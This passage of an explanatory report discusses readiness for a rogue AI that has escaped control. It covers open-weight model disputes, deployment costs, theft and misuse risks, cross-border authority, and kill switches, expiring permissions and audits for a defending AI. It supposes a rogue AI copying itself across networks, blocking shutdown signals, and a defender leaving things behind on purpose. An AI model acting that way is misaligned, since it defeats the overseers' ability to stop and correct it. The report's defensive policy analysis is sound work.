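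Governments have prepared less that is specific to this problem. The British and American testing bodies, AISI and CAISI, know a good deal about which models could be capable enough, but their role is to test models, not to deploy them against intruders. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. This suggests that Chinese officials take the danger seriously, but the listing does not itself provide a working defence.

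### Who should hold an unrestricted model?

The refusals Hugging Face met in July started a wider argument about open-weight models. The AI chipmaker Nvidia announced an Open Secure AI Alliance to give defenders open tools "they can trust and control". It argued that defenders who can't inspect, adapt and run advanced AI on their own machines will struggle when speed matters most. Alliance members and other companies, including OpenAI, signed a letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* describes the dispute.

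Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day. He agreed that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good, and said Anthropic had never advocated banning them. But he rejected the letter's claim that open access necessarily makes safeguards easier or helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely where attackers have a strong advantage, and he wanted rigorous testing before release to settle the question.

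Nvidia and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in this argument, since organisations that run their own models need chips and those that don't may pay Anthropic for access. The sides also overlap, as Nvidia was one of the first partners in Project Glasswing. Hugging Face took a milder position than Nvidia and didn't object to safeguards on hosted models.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more from an open model probably depends on the task. If everyone has a model that can find a software flaw in a day, and owners take three weeks to install the repair, attackers have most of those three weeks to use the flaw. Anthropic's trouble with patching supports Amodei here. But an attacker gains little from analysing logs to reconstruct its own attack, so a model that was good at log analysis but poor at breaking in would help defenders more.

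GLM-5.2 came fairly close to this, since it was useful for the analysis in July but much weaker at attacking than the best American models. This combination may not last, because skill at reading code helps with both analysis and attack, and open models keep improving.

A rogue AI may already be a better hacker than any open model, so open models would add less to its abilities than to a criminal's. But it could run them as helpers on stolen machines. Defenders also need a model of their own more when facing a rogue AI than when facing a criminal, because they might lose the internet or discover that their supplier's model is the one attacking them.

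A developer could meet the need Hugging Face had in July without publishing the model for everyone. It could license copies to a few hundred vetted organisations, to run on isolated machines. Defenders would have less freedom to inspect and adapt the model than Nvidia wants, and there would be more copies for someone to steal than Anthropic might accept. The developer could also stop supplying new versions to a careless organisation, whereas nobody can recall a model that anyone can download.

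### The costs of being ready

Computing is one of the smaller costs, and the isolated machines and the people on duty would cost far more. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes. If each of the 17,000 events in the July attack took 1,000 tokens to record, reading them all once would cost $425. Agents reread things many times, but even a hundred readings would cost $42,500, less than one analyst's annual salary in many countries.

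A prepared model also goes out of date. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the leading models when it came out, and three months of vetting would leave a model like it at least seven to ten months behind. That lag may not matter much for reading logs, but it might leave a hunter/killer AI too weak to stop a new rogue AI.

Someone might also steal the system. If 200 organisations each kept a copy of a hacking model, and each had a 0.5% chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 63%. A rogue AI would have good reason to look for a copy, both to use it and to find its weaknesses. The safest models to distribute widely are those that would do little harm if stolen, which is another reason to favour models for analysis over models for pursuit.

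The people who hold the system might misuse it. A government with an AI that can enter any network and delete programs could use it against journalists or a rival state, and claim it was fighting a rogue AI. Written rules won't prevent this if one agency can ignore them. Two separate bodies could each hold half of the key needed to start the system, though this would delay its use in a real emergency.

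Having a defending AI ready might also encourage developers to take more of the risks it is meant to guard against. Suppose developers run ten dangerous tests a year, each with a 1% chance of an escape, and one escape in five becomes a catastrophe. The yearly risk of catastrophe is about 2%. If a defending AI halves the chance that an escape becomes a catastrophe, the yearly risk falls to about 1%. But if developers feel safer and run 20 tests a year, the risk returns to about 2%, despite the cost of the defending AI.

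Nobody has measured whether AI developers would behave like this. Gruetzemacher expects making society sturdier to have some effects in the other direction. He argues that leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown in time if they knew hospitals and food supplies could survive it, and that an AI system considering a takeover would be less sure of success. A defending AI kept in reserve might not have the same effects. Regulators could reduce the problem by ignoring any defending AI when they decide whether to allow a dangerous test.

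Generous and colleagues complain that developers train AI on the methods people use to detect malicious behaviour and on public discussions of how to counter it. They compare this to giving an enemy one's war plans. But if everything about the defending AI is secret, outsiders can't check it. Defenders could publish the rules, including who may start the system, what it may do and when it must stop, and keep the detection methods and test cases private.

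### Entering other countries' networks

A rogue AI could cross a border in seconds, but a defending AI would need permission to follow it. A government can authorise a defending AI to act on its own agencies' machines and, through its courts, on private machines in its territory, but it has no general power to authorise one elsewhere. Gruetzemacher says that dealing with an AI spread across the world will require either coordination between countries or violating their sovereignty, though he does not discuss the politics.

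A hunter/killer AI that entered computers without permission could start a conflict. It would break in, copy itself and delete programs, so to the people who run those computers it would look just like the rogue AI or a foreign attack. Generous and colleagues add that nobody knows which actions involving AI countries would consider intolerable, or how they would react to an attack on their AI infrastructure. They recommend agreements on when such attacks are legal, and measures to build confidence between governments.

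A government could try to make its defending AI recognisable by warning other governments, signing each copy cryptographically, publishing a list of what the AI is allowed to do, and sending the AI's records to the countries it enters. A signature would prove who sent the AI, but not that it was harmless. A suspicious government might still think its rival had invented the rogue AI as a pretext, and would have no quick way to find out.

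It would be much safer for each country to run the defending AI on its own networks. The country that built the system would share the model and the test results, and the others could inspect, start and stop the model themselves. Some governments would lack the skill to do this or would refuse, and the rogue AI could keep running on their machines. The other countries could still block traffic from those countries, which is less dangerous than sending in an AI.

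Governments would have to agree on this beforehand. If 30 countries each had a 90% chance of consenting within a day, and decided independently, the chance that all of them would consent in time would be about 4%. With standing agreements, they would only have to confirm that the conditions had been met.

Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that existing organisations can act within their mandates without waiting for a new treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and a United Nations office could write procedures for cross-border AI incidents. These bodies could help countries coordinate, but each government would still decide whether to let a defending AI in.

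Players in all four RAND exercises thought cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI, and they wanted a private channel set up beforehand. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could let one government tell the other that an attack came from an AI nobody controls, which would help with the players' hardest problem. But the other government would still have to believe the message, and the channel doesn't settle what either country may do on the other's networks.

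### Ending the deployment

Gruetzemacher's rule for escalation is to keep each measure in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. That makes sense for a blocked network connection but would be dangerous for a defending AI. As with Reaper, nobody could be sure that the job was finished, so the AI's permission should instead end automatically every few hours unless officials renew it.

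Gruetzemacher says that a broken circuit breaker should leave systems disconnected. By the same reasoning, a defending AI should stop if its permission isn't renewed, but a rogue AI could then disable it by blocking the renewal messages. If permission lasted ten minutes, the rogue AI would have to block renewals for only that long, while if it lasted a week, people might be unable to stop a misbehaving defender for a week. One compromise is for the defender to lose its permission to delete and spread when contact fails, but keep reading logs.

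The person running the operation shouldn't also decide when to stop the defending AI, because they will tend to want more time to finish. A separate official could have the authority to end the operation without giving a reason, and each country could have the same authority over its own networks. The official and the countries would all need a way to stop the AI that doesn't depend on the AI itself, such as cutting power to the machines that run it.

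After that, staff would cancel the defending AI's passwords, change any others it had seen, and compare its account of what it did with records it couldn't alter. Gruetzemacher suggests that data centres restart in a "safe mode" after an incident until people have finished checking them. Machines that the defending AI had entered should restart the same way, because it might have left something behind by mistake or on purpose.

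Some of those machines would be damaged, and it isn't clear who would pay. Help Net Security notes that OpenAI and Hugging Face settled their dispute when Hugging Face joined the Trusted Access programme, which left liability unresolved for the next case. Governments could promise in advance to compensate owners for damage done by an authorised defending AI. Without that promise, owners who might lose a working server and get nothing for it have a good reason to refuse access, and the rogue AI could hide on the machines of those who refuse.
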